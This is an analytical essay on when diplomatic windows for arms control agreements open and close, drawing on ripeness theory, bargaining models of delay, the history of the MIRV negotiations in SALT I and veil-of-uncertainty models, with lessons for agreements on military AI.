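# Timing in international technology agreements: why diplomatic windows open and close, and what this means for AI

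## What is a diplomatic window, and how can anyone tell that one is open?

Arms control is agreement between states to limit the weapons they develop, hold or use. *Arms Control and Nonproliferation*, a catalogue of treaties by the Congressional Research Service, defines it more widely, as any military cooperation between potential enemies that makes war less likely, less destructive or cheaper to prepare for. Some agreements are reached within months, while others are still under discussion when the governments that wanted them leave office or armies start using the weapon. The same timing problem now arises for artificial intelligence, above all in the talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention.

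A diplomatic window is a period in which every party that must consent would accept the same text. The text need not exist yet, so a window can open and close without anyone noticing. How many parties must consent depends on the procedure. Under a consensus rule, any state can block a decision, so the most reluctant state limits what the others can achieve. The talks on autonomous weapons, held within the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), follow this rule. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, by Wan, Tefera and colleagues, recounts how states that wanted to ban cluster munitions left the CCW in 2007 and allowed voting instead. They got their treaty, but without the United States, Russia or China. The change of procedure opened a window for an agreement among fewer states, but not for one that needed those three.

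### What closes a window, and at which stage

Deployment of the technology can close a window. Once armed forces have built their plans around a weapon, a limit that would have required little sacrifice becomes much harder to accept. Wan and colleagues think that military AI has not yet reached this point. A window can also close when a government falls or its priorities change, or when relations between the parties break down and terms that both once accepted no longer look safe to either. Russia and the United States have lost two nuclear treaties amid such a breakdown. The INF Treaty on intermediate-range missiles was abandoned in 2019, and New START expired in February 2026 with no successor. Some of these causes are easier to reverse than others. An election may bring back a government that wants the treaty, but an army rarely gives up a weapon it relies on.

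An agreement normally passes through five stages, and a window can close at any of them. States first adopt a mandate, a formal decision that sets what a negotiating body may produce and by when. They then negotiate a text. A government signs the text to declare that it intends to join, and later ratifies it, usually after approval at home, to consent to be bound. The treaty enters into force, usually after a set number of ratifications, and then binds the states that have ratified it.

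The people who must consent to an agreement change as it moves from negotiation to ratification and beyond. A US president can sign a treaty, but ratification requires the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. The Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1999, and the treaty has still not entered into force, although the monitoring network built for it already gathers data on nuclear tests. The United States also signed the 2013 Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates weapon sales between countries, but never ratified it, and in April 2019 President Trump announced that the country would withdraw.

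In *Signed but Not Sealed*, Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues (2026) looked for the causes of this gap between signature and ratification in a database of 128 agreements. They tested whether the gap was larger for treaties with more verification (the means by which parties check that the others keep an agreement), for treaties with procedures for compliance and disputes, and for multilateral rather than bilateral treaties. None of these features had a statistically significant relationship with the gap. They suspect domestic politics instead, partly because a change of government becomes more likely the longer a treaty waits for ratification. They base that explanation on earlier literature and individual cases, since they could use the data only to rule out causes. A gap does not always mean that a treaty has failed. The Outer Space Treaty has been in force since 1967, although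 27% of its signatories have not ratified it.

### Ripeness: a painful deadlock and a way out

Most of the theory about when parties are ready to agree comes from the study of wars. In *Ripeness*, the political scientist Zartman (2000) develops the view that good terms are useless until the parties are ready to settle, a state he calls ripeness. Once they are ready, they often take up proposals that have been around for years. He contrasts this with the view that parties settle when somebody finds the right terms.

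A diplomatic window begins with a mutually hurting stalemate, a deadlock that hurts both sides more than they are willing to bear and that neither can break alone. The two sides need not suffer equally or for the same reasons. A recent or looming catastrophe adds urgency, though Zartman does not include it in the definition.

Zartman describes the effect of a painful stalemate with two standard games. In both, a side does best by holding out while the other concedes, and next best when both concede. In the prisoner's dilemma, conceding alone is worse than a continued fight, so each side fights on whatever it expects the other to do. In the game of chicken, a continued fight is the worst outcome. A stalemate that hurts enough moves the parties from the prisoner's dilemma to chicken. Each would still prefer the other to give way first, which helps explain why Zartman treats ripeness as something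 that the parties or a mediator must seize.

Besides feeling pain, each party must see a way out. It must sense that a negotiated solution is possible and that the other side will respond to concessions with its own, though nobody has to know yet what the solution is.

Both elements are perceptions. If leaders do not feel trapped, there is no hurting stalemate, however obvious the deadlock looks from outside. El Salvador's civil war shows how leaders can come to feel trapped. In November 1989 the rebels launched their largest offensive and entered the capital, but they failed to overthrow the government or set off a popular uprising. During the offensive, the country's elites learned that the army could not protect them. Alvaro de Soto, who mediated for the United Nations, said serious talks became possible with that offensive.

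Ripeness explains only why talks begin. To conclude them, negotiators need what Zartman calls a mutually enticing opportunity, meaning terms that both sides prefer to the status quo. In his later chapter *Ripeness revisited*, he describes the stalemate as the push and these terms as the pull. A deal that rests on the push alone tends to collapse as soon as one side again thinks it can win, and he gives Vietnam after 1973 as an example. A diplomatic window therefore differs from ripeness, since parties may be desperate to talk and still have no text that all of them would accept. In principle, they might also accept a text without being in a painful stalemate.

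Ripe moments can be brief or long. Zartman (2001) warns in *The Timing of Peace Initiatives* that failing to use one often ends it sooner, because the parties lose faith in negotiation or regain their hope of winning.

### Readiness as a matter of degree

The psychologist Dean Pruitt found ripeness theory too rigid. *The Combined Ripeness Model* (Gunter, 2011) lists his objections. He objected that the theory covers only the start of negotiation and treats ripeness as either present or absent, although willingness to negotiate varies in degree. He also objected that it requires the causes of ripeness to affect both sides at once, and that it lists those causes without sorting them into types.

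Pruitt replaced the single state with two quantities for each side: its motivation to end the conflict, and its optimism that it can reach an agreement which will bind the other. A party low in one can make up for it with the other. Gunter puts this as a formula:

motivation₁ × optimism₁ = S = motivation₂ × optimism₂

Here S is the minimum product of motivation and optimism at which a party will negotiate. If S is 21, a party with an optimism of 7 needs a motivation of at least 3. The numbers have no unit, and Gunter offers them only as an illustration. S makes more sense as a threshold that each side must reach than as a value that both must hit exactly. Because motivation and optimism are multiplied, a party with no optimism will not negotiate however much it suffers.

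Readiness theory also drops the requirement that both sides be hurting. In Pruitt's reading of the Paris talks that ended the American war in Vietnam, the United States faced a hurting stalemate while North Vietnam saw an attractive opportunity. This version is more useful for technology agreements, because states seldom want a limit for the same reasons or to the same degree.

### Can anyone see ripeness before the talks succeed?

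According to Gunter, the main criticism of ripeness is that most of its signs become visible only in retrospect. Several scholars, including Marieke Kleiboer, Roy Licklider and Barbara Walter, have gone further and called the concept circular. An analyst who calls a conflict ripe because talks began cannot then use its ripeness to explain why they began.

Zartman replies that ripeness is necessary but not sufficient for serious negotiation. Some ripe moments pass unused, so ripeness is not the same as success. Observers can also look for signs of ripeness beforehand: leaders who say they are suffering, deadlocked and unable to bear further escalation, figures on casualties and material losses that support those claims, and statements that a deal with the other side is possible. Chester Crocker, the American diplomat who mediated between Angola, Cuba and South Africa in the 1980s, found such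 signs on the battlefield and in the parties' conduct, but he still called correct timing "a matter of feel and instinct".

This answers the charge of circularity, but it is less help to a diplomat who has to decide this month. When US Secretary of State James Baker visited Belgrade in June 1991, he judged that the Yugoslav parties did not yet feel enough danger for a serious dialogue. Richard Holbrooke, who later negotiated the peace in Bosnia, called that a crucial misreading. Zartman concedes that the theory does not indicate when a party will stop trying to break out of a stalemate and start looking for terms, and that pain sometimes hardens resistance. His claim also covers only "serious" talks, which he admits are hard to tell from tactical ones at the start. If a critic cites a negotiation that began without a hurting stalemate, a defender of the theory can therefore always reply that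 it was not serious.

Attempts to predict when a conflict is ripe also have a poor record. Gunter examined two conflicts that theorists had misjudged. They expected one in the Philippines to be ripe when it was not, and they expected one in Northern Ireland not to be ripe when it was. His model combines six theories and accounts for both cases, but a model with that many parts can be made to fit almost any outcome once it is known. Gunter says he did not set out to build a predictive model.

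### When nothing hurts yet

This theory fits badly with a technology that has not yet harmed anyone, and Zartman acknowledges the same problem with prevention in general. He considers early diplomacy unpromising because ripeness depends on conflict, so someone would have to make a dispute worse to ripen it.

His best counterexample is South Africa, where the government and its opponents negotiated from 1990 to 1994 more because both saw a catastrophe coming than because of present casualties. Expected harm can therefore lead parties to negotiate, as actual harm does. It is doubtful how far this applies to technology. The South African parties had fought each other for decades and could judge what more fighting would bring, but governments considering limits on a new technology must estimate a harm without precedent, and they may disagree about who would suffer it.

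A race to develop a technology also lacks a stalemate, because each side can still hope to get ahead without an agreement. *Ripeness revisited* calls a comfortable deadlock a "soft, stable, self-serving stalemate", which leaves the future open and forces no risky decision. A government in that position can put off an agreement with little immediate harm, even one that would benefit it (bargaining models of delay explain why it might). Attractive terms then have to provide most of the motivation to negotiate that pain provides in a war. Zartman found few cases in which attractive terms alone had opened talks. If he is right, treaties that ban a weapon before anyone has used it should be rare, and each one that exists is evidence against the strict form of his theory.

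The number of parties adds a further difficulty. Zartman wrote about conflicts between two sides. Gunter, discussing the war in Afghanistan, asks which members of a coalition must feel the stalemate before talks can begin. In a body that decides by consensus, all members must feel it, or at least all who are unwilling to stand aside.

An observer can still adapt Zartman's signs. Instead of casualty figures, the evidence would be officials on each side who describe unrestrained development as a danger to their own side, say the other side would keep a bargain, and have the authority to commit their own government. A draft agreement that no necessary party has rejected would be even stronger evidence. Governments need not wait for these signs before acting. CNAS (2022), a think tank in Washington, argues that dialogue and early policy steps can improve the chances of later agreements on military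 AI.

### What a count of treaties can show

Another way to look for diplomatic windows is to count past agreements. The Alva Myrdal Centre's *Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements* describes a database of arms control agreements since 1817. Researchers at Uppsala University first released the database in 2024 and extended it in 2025. Wan and colleagues used it during a two-day research sprint in April 2026 to sort 128 agreements, dated 1817 to 2021, by the oversight they provide.

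| Level of oversight | What it means |
|---|---|
| Verified compliance | An independent body has access rights and can confirm what states report |
| Demonstrated compliance | States report on themselves and nobody checks |
| Consultation | Parties can raise concerns, with no binding mechanism |
| None | No oversight of any kind |

Nearly 40% of the agreements were in the bottom group. The number of new agreements with independent verification fell from 17 in the 1990s to none in the 2000s, then rose to two in the 2010s, including New START. Wan and colleagues conclude that a window opened in the late Cold War and closed when post-Soviet optimism collapsed.

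They count the INF Treaty among the achievements of the period, although its inspectors came from the rival power. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, describe thirty Americans who lived beside a Soviet missile factory for thirteen years. "Independent" inspection in the top category evidently includes inspection by an adversary as well as by a neutral agency. A separate Alva Myrdal Centre study (2026) of 31 agreements treats the choice between the two as one of several factors that decide how strong a system is, along with the depth of access and whether inspections happen automatically or on request.

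A fall from 17 to zero is too large to dismiss as an accident of coding, and it suggests that conditions for verified agreements got worse. The signing dates don't show exactly when this happened, because the talks may have run for years beforehand. The 17 agreements were not necessarily separate successes, since the end of the Cold War may have led to many of them. Countries still reached other agreements in the 2000s, such as the cluster munitions treaty, so if a window closed, it was the one for verification.

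The database does not measure the cause either. Wan and colleagues attribute the good years to "mutual trust at a moment of high mutual vulnerability". They write later in the same essay that the most durable systems arose when adversaries had everything to lose from undetected cheating and no other way to discover it. This second explanation sounds more like distrust, and a diplomat who relied on it would look for quite different moments than one who relied on the first.

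The most serious gap in a list of concluded treaties is that it leaves out failed attempts, such as the verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention that major powers blocked in 2001. In a decade without new verified treaties, governments may have tried and failed to agree, or they may have seen little left to propose because earlier treaties already covered the main issues. Kreps's *The Institutional Design of Arms Control Agreements* provides a dataset of all arms control agreements proposed since 1945, with dates of signature and entry into force for those that got that far. An analyst could use it to calculate the share of proposals that succeeded in each decade, which comes closer to measuring a window than a count of successes does.

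## Why do governments that would gain from an agreement put it off?

Some proposals fail even though every party would have gained from them. A government may put off such a deal because it is holding out for a larger share of the gains, expects to be stronger later, or wants information it does not yet have. It may also be negotiating only to gain time or to look cooperative. These motives are hard to tell apart from outside because in each case the talks continue without an agreement. A government can also have several of them at once.

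### Holding out for better terms

Theories of cooperation between states often start from the shadow of the future, the weight that states give to later gains and losses when they decide what to do now. Two states that expect to deal with each other for decades have reason to keep an agreement, because cheating today would lose them years of cooperation. Many scholars concluded that a longer shadow makes agreement more likely. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, objected that this explains only why states keep an agreement. They must first choose one, and there are nearly always several that both would prefer to no agreement but rank differently.

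He therefore models cooperation in two phases. Two states first bargain over which of two possible deals to adopt. Then they decide again and again whether to keep it, and if either cheats, both stop cooperating for good. A state will keep the deal if

rΔ ≤ ln[(a + c) / (a − z)]

Here z is what the state gets per year from the deal, a is what it gets per year while it cheats and the other side still complies, and c is what it loses per year once cooperation has collapsed. Δ is the time the other side needs to detect cheating and respond. The discount rate r is higher the less the state cares about later payoffs, so a long shadow of the future means a low r. The condition is easier to meet when r is low or Δ is short. It must hold for both states, so a lopsided deal is harder to enforce, because the state with the smaller share has more to gain from cheating.

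In the bargaining phase, a low r has the opposite effect. A state that cares about the distant future values a better deal more, because it will enjoy the difference for longer. It also loses less by waiting another year. Both sides therefore hold out longer.

A simplified version with yearly rounds shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a deal is worth 10 a year, and the two parties can split it only 6 to 4, with each wanting the 6. Every year until they have a deal, they choose simultaneously whether to yield or hold out. If only one yields, it gets 4 a year from then on and the other gets 6. If both yield, each gets 4 a year. If both hold out, neither gets anything that year. A payoff next year is worth d times the same payoff this year, so a d close to 1 means a long shadow of the future.

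Let p be the probability that the other side yields this year. Yielding now is worth 4/(1 − d), the present value of 4 a year for ever. Holding out is worth 6/(1 − d) if the other side yields. If it does not, the state gets nothing this year and faces the same choice next year, which is worth 4d/(1 − d) today. When neither side can predict the other, they settle into a pattern in which yielding and holding out are worth the same:

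4 = 6p + 4d(1 − p), which gives p = 4(1 − d) / (6 − 4d)

| Value of next year's payoff (d) | Chance that each side yields in a given year | Chance of agreement in the first year | Expected delay in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2/3 | 89% | 0.1 |
| 0.9 | 1/6 | 31% | 2.3 |
| 0.95 | 1/11 | 17% | 4.8 |
| 0.99 | 1/51 | 4% | 24.8 |

At d = 0.9, each side holds out with probability 5/6 in any given year, so both hold out with probability 25/36. They reach agreement with probability 11/36 each year, which makes the average delay 25/11, or about 2.3 years. At d = 0.95, the average delay is 4.8 years, even though the deal and the stakes are the same.

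On average, each side gets the same by holding out as it would have got by yielding on the first day, so a fifth of the deal's value is lost. The game also has solutions without delay. If everyone knows that one side will never yield, the other does best to yield at once. That gives a government a reason to look immovable, for example by making public promises it would be embarrassed to break.

Fearon accepts that his result depends partly on assuming the parties cannot split the gains 5 to 5. In models where both sides know everything about each other and can offer any split, they usually agree immediately, however patient they are. If each is unsure what the other would accept, long delays can return, but some versions of the theory then predict the reverse of his result, with agreement coming sooner the less the parties lose by waiting. Fearon defends the two-deal version on practical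 grounds. A government that needs the support of ministries, armed forces and legislators may find it very hard to produce a new offer, so it repeats the old one and waits.

Governments often delay concessions in trade talks. In the Kennedy Round of the 1960s, negotiators made the decisive concessions in May 1967, just before the US government's authority to negotiate ran out. In the next big dispute over farm subsidies, the United States and the European Community let several deadlines pass while each waited for the other to back down. Fearon also compares border disputes with joint interventions in currency markets. A border settlement would last indefinitely, and stand-offs can go on for decades, whereas governments frequently arrange joint currency interventions.

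I would not lean heavily on that comparison if

 it were the only evidence, because border disputes differ from currency deals in much more than how long a settlement would last. Fearon himself says that discount rates are hard to measure and that a handful of cases is unlikely to reveal their effect. There is also a selection problem. States seldom bargain seriously over limits that they think nobody could enforce. A researcher who studies only serious negotiations will therefore find plenty of haggling over terms and little fear of cheating, even if fear of cheating kept many other talks from starting.

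If Fearon is right, an agreement with a short fixed term should be easier to conclude than a permanent one, because less depends on its exact terms. The drawback is that the parties soon have to bargain again.

### Waiting for information

In a second version of the model, each state knows how much it would lose without a deal but not how much the other would. A state that can live comfortably without an agreement can wait longer than one that needs it, so a long wait shows the other side that it must offer good terms. A state can't prove that it is comfortable just by saying so, because a desperate state could say the same. The less harm delay does, the longer a state has to wait to convince the other side.

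Governments also wait for facts that no party yet knows, such as whether a weapon works or whether inspectors could detect a violation. Waiting makes sense if the answer could change the decision and will arrive while the choice is still open. With a new weapon, the answer often arrives too late because the tests that show what the weapon can do also bring it closer to use. Better information can even divide the parties by revealing whom a rule would favour.

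Governments have sometimes gained by waiting for better ways to verify an agreement. In the 1950s the Soviet Union refused to let inspectors onto its territory, and the United States argued that limits without inspection were dangerous. From the early 1960s, reconnaissance satellites let each side count the other's missile launchers. Fearon says the satellites made serious talks on missile numbers possible. He also cites the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963. After six years of arguing about inspections for a ban on all nuclear tests, the two governments settled for a narrower ban that each could check from outside the other's territory.

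### Expecting to be stronger later

In June 1955 the US Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, wrote that the Soviet bloc's economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and concluded that the United States should not give up this bargaining power for little in return. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista takes such statements to mean that most US officials preferred an unlimited arms race to any agreement they could imagine reaching with Moscow. Fearon thinks that Dulles and President Eisenhower saw the race as costly but expected the Soviets to give way first. If Evangelista is right, there was no diplomatic window to miss. On Fearon's reading, Washington may have passed up terms that both sides would have preferred to the race because it hoped for better ones.

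Soviet leaders made a similar calculation in the following decade. Kieninger (2016) describes in *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* how they rejected a 1964 US proposal to freeze strategic weapons, which would have locked in their inferiority. When President Johnson pressed Premier Kosygin to start arms talks at their 1967 meeting in Glassboro, New Jersey, Kosygin kept changing the subject. The Kremlin wanted to catch up before it negotiated. Such calculations make it hard for rivals to be ready to negotiate at the same time, because the side that is behind wants to catch up first and the side that is ahead may think its lead will last.

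A side that expects to grow stronger will struggle to get a deal now by promising not to use its later strength, because nobody can hold it to that promise. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, and it is central to Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) and Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006).

Suppose two rivals could share gains of 10 a year for two years. One is ahead today but will lose its lead by next year. If it breaks off the talks and exploits its lead now, it can secure 7 in each year, or 14 in all. The rivalry destroys 2 a year and leaves the other side with 1. Both would do better under a deal that gave the leader 7.5 a year and its rival 2.5. But next year the rival will be strong enough to reopen the deal and leave the former leader with only 2. To match the 14 it could get by breaking off, the leader would need 12 this year, and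 there are only 10 to share. If it could secure only 5 a year by breaking off, it would need 8 this year, which the rival could concede. The problem is therefore severe when power shifts a lot in a short time, as Powell stressed.

The same reasoning applies to civil wars. Fearon's *Fighting Rather than Bargaining* attributes some long insurgencies to the rebels' fear that the government will break a peace agreement once it has recovered its strength. Jervis's *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War* argues that a state which expects its position to get much worse may rationally attack even if striking first brings only a slight advantage.

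Unlike a general promise of restraint, an arms agreement can sometimes avoid the problem. If the shift in power would come from a particular weapon, a limit on that weapon that both sides can check will prevent the shift. The limit will not help much if the rising side's strength comes from something else, as in Dulles's argument about the American economy. It also will not help if only one side has mastered the technology, because a freeze then preserves that side's advantage.

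### Talking without wanting a deal

Fred Iklé, a strategist who later ran the US arms control agency, wrote about negotiation for side effects in *How Nations Negotiate* (1964). A government may not want the agreement under discussion and may negotiate instead to win over public opinion, learn about its opponent, keep a line of contact open or gain time.

At the Geneva summit of 1955, the United States proposed "Open Skies", under which each superpower would let the other photograph its territory from the air. According to Fearon, Dulles supported the plan because it would divert public and allied pressure for arms control while the United States pursued an arms race in which it was doing well. Fearon expects talks meant to divert pressure especially where governments believe that nobody could enforce a real limit. They may still sign an agreement, but it will probably be vague.

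To judge whether a government wants an agreement, an observer can look at whether it makes offers the other side could plausibly accept, and at what it does when the other side accepts one. Neither sign is conclusive, because a government that withdraws an offer may never have meant it, or may have decided it could get more.

### MIRVs and the first SALT agreement

A missile with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs) carries several nuclear warheads and can send each to a different target. The United States developed MIRVs in the 1960s as a cheap way to add warheads and to overwhelm anti-ballistic missile (ABM) defences, which the Soviet Union was building around Moscow. MIRVs also made a surprise attack more tempting, because one missile could now destroy several enemy missiles in their silos, and a side that waited risked losing its own missiles this way.

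Any ban had to come early because of how each side could check it. Satellites and radar could detect flight tests, so a ban on testing would not have needed inspectors. But once a country had finished testing, nobody could tell from outside whether a missile in its silo carried one warhead or several, so a ban on deployment alone would have required inspections.

In June 1968 Kosygin signalled he was ready for concrete talks on strategic weapons. The United States first flight-tested MIRVs on 16 August. A few days later, Soviet-led forces invaded Czechoslovakia, and the talks did not begin. The American diplomat Raymond Garthoff believes that Johnson would otherwise have been prepared to propose a complete ban on both MIRVs and ABM systems.

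President Nixon took office in January 1969, and the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in Helsinki that November. In the meantime, the United States kept testing MIRVs. According to a White House memorandum cited by Kieninger, it had completed seven flight tests of MIRVs on Minuteman missiles by June 1969 and planned to carry out the remaining 21 over the next twelve months.

Gerard Smith, who headed the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and led the US delegation, wanted to use this time. His plan, "Stop Where We Are", would have frozen the number of missile launchers and banned MIRVs and ABM systems. His agency calculated that the Soviets could eventually aim 3,200 warheads at the American missile force by putting eight on each of 400 large missiles. Even staff of Nixon's national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, found the plan attractive. Nixon refused to let Smith present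 it. Neither delegation raised MIRVs at Helsinki.

In April 1970 both governments finally made proposals, which did not fit together:

| | Flight testing | Production | Deployment | On-site inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US proposal | Banned | Allowed | Banned | Required |
| Soviet proposal | Allowed | Banned | Banned | None |

Each proposal favored the country that made it. Under the American proposal, the United States, which had already tested MIRVs, could have kept building and storing them, while the Soviet Union could not have tested its first one. The Soviet proposal would have let the Soviet Union catch up in testing, and the United States would have had to trust it not to produce or deploy MIRVs.

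Kieninger argues that the White House wrote its proposal so that Moscow would refuse it. Nixon and Kissinger wanted MIRVs, but Congress was pressing for a ban. In April 1970 the Senate had voted 72 to 6 for a resolution calling for a halt to the deployment of strategic weapons. Michael Krepon, in Arms Control Wonk's *MIRVs and Remorse, Sort Of* (2009), points out that the US conditions went beyond inspection of missiles to cover Soviet air-defence missiles and require the dismantling of early-warning radars. Kissinger wrote in his memoirs that the offer would give the administration "the positive public posture of having favored comprehensive limitations". That public benefit is close to what Iklé meant by side effects.

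Smith sent a telegram on 20 May 1970 asking for permission to explore how the Soviets would react to changes in the US position, according to a list of documents in the Office of the Historian's *Round Two at Vienna, April 18–August 13, 1970*. A member of the delegation later told WGBH, the Boston broadcaster, that the delegation had asked to add a ban on production and that Washington had refused.

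Most accounts date the first American deployment to June 1970, when the Air Force began installing Minuteman III missiles, though Kieninger puts it in 1971 or 1972. By his account, the United States had finished its tests by that summer, and Moscow would no longer accept a ban on testing alone. John McCloy, who chaired the president's advisory committee on arms control, warned Nixon on 27 June that a MIRV ban might be impossible to negotiate later if it was dropped from the main package.

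In the SALT I agreements of May 1972, a treaty limited each side to two anti-ballistic missile (ABM) sites, and a five-year interim agreement covered offensive missiles. The interim agreement froze the number of launchers but left out missiles with several warheads (MIRVs), as Atomic Archive's *Easing The Tensions* explains. The Soviet Union could keep more launchers, while the United States had more warheads, about 5,900 compared with 3,700 by the White House's count. Kissinger assured senators that this lead would last for the term of the agreement even if the Soviets deployed their own MIRVs.

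In May 1973, Kissinger tried to persuade the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, not to test MIRVs on land-based missiles. Brezhnev refused because the United States would have kept its own MIRVs. In private, Kissinger called the US position "so cynical that I'm embarrassed to put it forward". The Soviet Union began testing MIRVs that summer and deploying them in 1974, after which it added about 500 warheads a year to its land-based missiles. At Vladivostok in November 1974, the two sides provisionally agreed on a ceiling of 1,320 MIRVed launchers each, which left both plenty of room to build more.

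Kissinger told reporters that December, "I wish I had thought through the implications of a MIRVed world more thoughtfully". In 1979 he told a Senate committee that both countries would have been better off if they could have avoided developing MIRVs. But he had been warned. Smith's agency had estimated the danger in 1969, and in a July 1970 memorandum, according to Krepon's post on Arms Control Wonk, Kissinger himself told Nixon that Soviet MIRVs would make American missiles vulnerable. More time to gather information would probably not have changed the decision.

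### Was a MIRV ban ever available?

The best evidence that Moscow would have agreed comes from the delegation member WGBH interviewed. Senior Soviet officials told him they believed their government would have accepted a ban on testing, even though the United States had tested MIRVs and the Soviet Union had not. This evidence is second-hand, and the Soviet leadership never had to make the decision. Kieninger, whose study draws mainly on American sources, says it remains unknown whether Moscow would have accepted Smith's plan.

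Sceptics can point to the Soviet proposal, which would have banned MIRV production but left testing free, as one would expect from a country that meant to catch up. The Soviet government had also refused to freeze an inferior position before. *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), a set of US briefing points on the agreements, describes the Soviet counterproposal as in effect a rejection of MIRV limits, because nobody could verify a production ban without inspectors. In a 1983 *Time* essay, *A New Approach to Arms Control*, Kissinger claimed that the Soviets had ignored American hints about a ban. Krepon finds this unconvincing and asks why Washington would only hint about something so important.

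Kissinger's stronger argument in the same essay was that a ban on MIRVs alone would have stopped the only funded US offensive programme that could offset the rapid growth of the Soviet missile force. The Nixon Foundation's *A Glimpse of Nixon's Strategic Arms Concerns* (2016) reports Smith's own estimate that the Soviet Union had 900 intercontinental missile launchers in 1968 and would have 1,100 to 1,500 by 1970. The United States had stopped at 1,054.

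This is a good argument against a separate MIRV ban but a weaker one against Smith's plan, which would have stopped the Soviet build-up as well. But the plan also required more of Moscow, which would have had to halt its missile programme just as it was drawing level with the United States and accept that only the Americans had tested MIRVs. In return, Moscow would have avoided a MIRV race in which it was behind, as well as the expensive race in missile defences that it wanted to avoid. Soviet leaders might well have accepted these terms, but nobody can show that they would have.

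Limits on missile defences offered another way to restrain MIRVs, since the need to penetrate those defences was a main justification for them. In April 1970 the United States proposed restricting ABM systems to the two capitals, and the Soviets quickly accepted. University of Virginia Press' *Nixon and Arms Control* recounts that in December Moscow formally proposed concluding an ABM agreement first and leaving offensive weapons for later. Kissinger had already turned down a separate ABM deal that summer. He was holding out for better terms, because he wanted to keep a means of pressing Moscow to restrain its missile build-up. By December, however, the American MIRV tests were complete, so even a full ABM ban would have removed a reason for having MIRVs without making a ban on them any easier to verify.

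The record does not show that a diplomatic window, strictly defined, ever opened for a MIRV ban, because the Nixon White House would not have accepted any text that Moscow was likely to sign. The most promising period ran from Kosygin's letter of June 1968 to the end of the American tests in the summer of 1970. For most of that time Nixon could have found out whether the Soviets would agree without giving up much, since he could have kept the tests running until they answered. He did not ask because he expected the American lead to last. The Soviet Union began deploying MIRVs about four years after the United States, and by then, as Kieninger puts it, Washington had nothing left to offer in exchange for limits on them.

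## Is it easier to agree before a technology is in use or after it has done harm?

Supporters of early rules for new weapons argue that governments are more willing to agree while none of them knows who will lead. By the time Nixon had to decide about MIRVs (multiple warheads on one missile that can each hit a separate target), his government knew it was ahead. A few years earlier, neither superpower could have been sure of that, and each had more reason to fear that the other would develop them first. Sceptics reply that governments rarely give anything up to avoid a danger they have never experienced, and that diplomats should instead prepare to negotiate after a disaster.

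### Agreeing before anyone knows who will lead

Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan, two theorists of constitutional rules, coined the term "veil of uncertainty" in 1985 for a condition in which no party yet knows whether a rule will favour or harm it. The political scientist Oran Young applied the idea to bargaining between states. In *Political leadership and regime formation* (1991), he distinguishes it from John Rawls's veil of ignorance, which asks people to imagine that they do not know their own place in society. Behind a veil of uncertainty, the parties know who they are but cannot easily predict how an arrangement will affect them over time. Brennan and Buchanan thought this uncertainty was greater for general, long-lasting rules, because nobody can foresee every situation in which such a rule will apply.

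Suppose two rivals could each develop a new weapon. Without a ban, the state that leads gains 3 and the laggard loses 5. A ban leaves both at 0. A state that puts its chance of leading at p expects this much without a ban:

3p − 5(1 − p) = 8p − 5

Suppose two rivals are competing to develop a technology. The winner gains 3 and the loser loses 5, while a ban leaves both at 0. A side with probability p of winning expects 3p − 5(1 − p) without a ban, so it prefers the ban when p is below 5/8, or 62.5%, and refuses it when p is higher. At even odds each side expects to lose 1, so both would sign. Tests and budgets gradually reveal who is ahead. Once one side's chance passes 62.5%, that side refuses and the window closes, although the two rivals together still lose 2 without a ban.

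The window can also close even if nobody learns more about who will lead, because uncertainty helps only if the parties admit to it. If each side puts its own chance of leading at 70%, each expects a gain of 0.6 and refuses. They cannot both be right, since their chances add up to 140%, but a government that hears mostly from its own weapons laboratories could easily make such an estimate.

Na and Shin (1998), in *International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty*, worked out an early formal version of the argument, for pollution. Three countries first decide whether to join an agreement and then choose how much pollution to cut. A cut made anywhere benefits everyone, but some countries benefit more than others. In its simplest form, a country's payoff is

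θX − x²/2

Here X is the total cut by all three countries, x is the country's own cut, and θ is its benefit from each unit of the total. Members of an agreement choose the cuts that maximise their joint payoff, while a country outside maximises its own. If the three negotiate before they learn who benefits most, they all have the same expectations, and an agreement among all three is stable, meaning that none would gain by leaving. If they negotiate afterwards, a three-country agreement is never stable, and either two countries cooperate or none do.

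For example, suppose the three values of θ are 1, 2 and 3, and chance decides which country gets which. Before they find out, each country expects its value to be 2. Under a full agreement each cuts 6 (the sum of the three benefits), so the total cut is 18 and each country expects a net benefit of 2 × 18 − 18 = 18. A country that left would cut 2 while the others cut 4 each, and it would also expect a net benefit of 18.

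| Benefit per unit (θ) | Payoff in the full agreement | Payoff if this country alone leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (what each expects before learning) | 18 | 18 |
| 1 | 0 | 10.5 |
| 2 | 18 | 18 |
| 3 | 36 | 22.5 |

Once the countries learn how much each benefits, the one that benefits least would be paying for cuts that mostly help others, so it leaves. In this example the other two also split up, and the combined payoff falls from 54 to 29. Na and Shin conclude that countries are more likely to form a coalition the sooner they negotiate, and that better scientific information may even leave them worse off.

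The result is fragile because it depends on two assumptions. The first is that an indifferent country chooses to join, since before learning a country gets exactly as much by leaving the agreement as by staying. The second is that there are only three countries. In *International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty*, Finus and Pintassilgo allowed for any number and found that only three would form a stable agreement before learning, however many took part in the talks.

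They also let the countries that gain most compensate the others, which removes most of the advantage of early talks. In the example above, the country with a benefit of 3 could pay the country with a benefit of 1 anything from 10.5 to 13.5, and both would rather stay. Groups of nine or more countries form larger coalitions when they know their benefits and can make such payments than when they don't yet know their benefits. Fujita (2005), in *The Effects of Learning on the Existence of Stable International Environmental Agreements*, likewise found that timing makes little difference when side payments are possible, if the members respond to a defection by returning to the cuts each would make alone.

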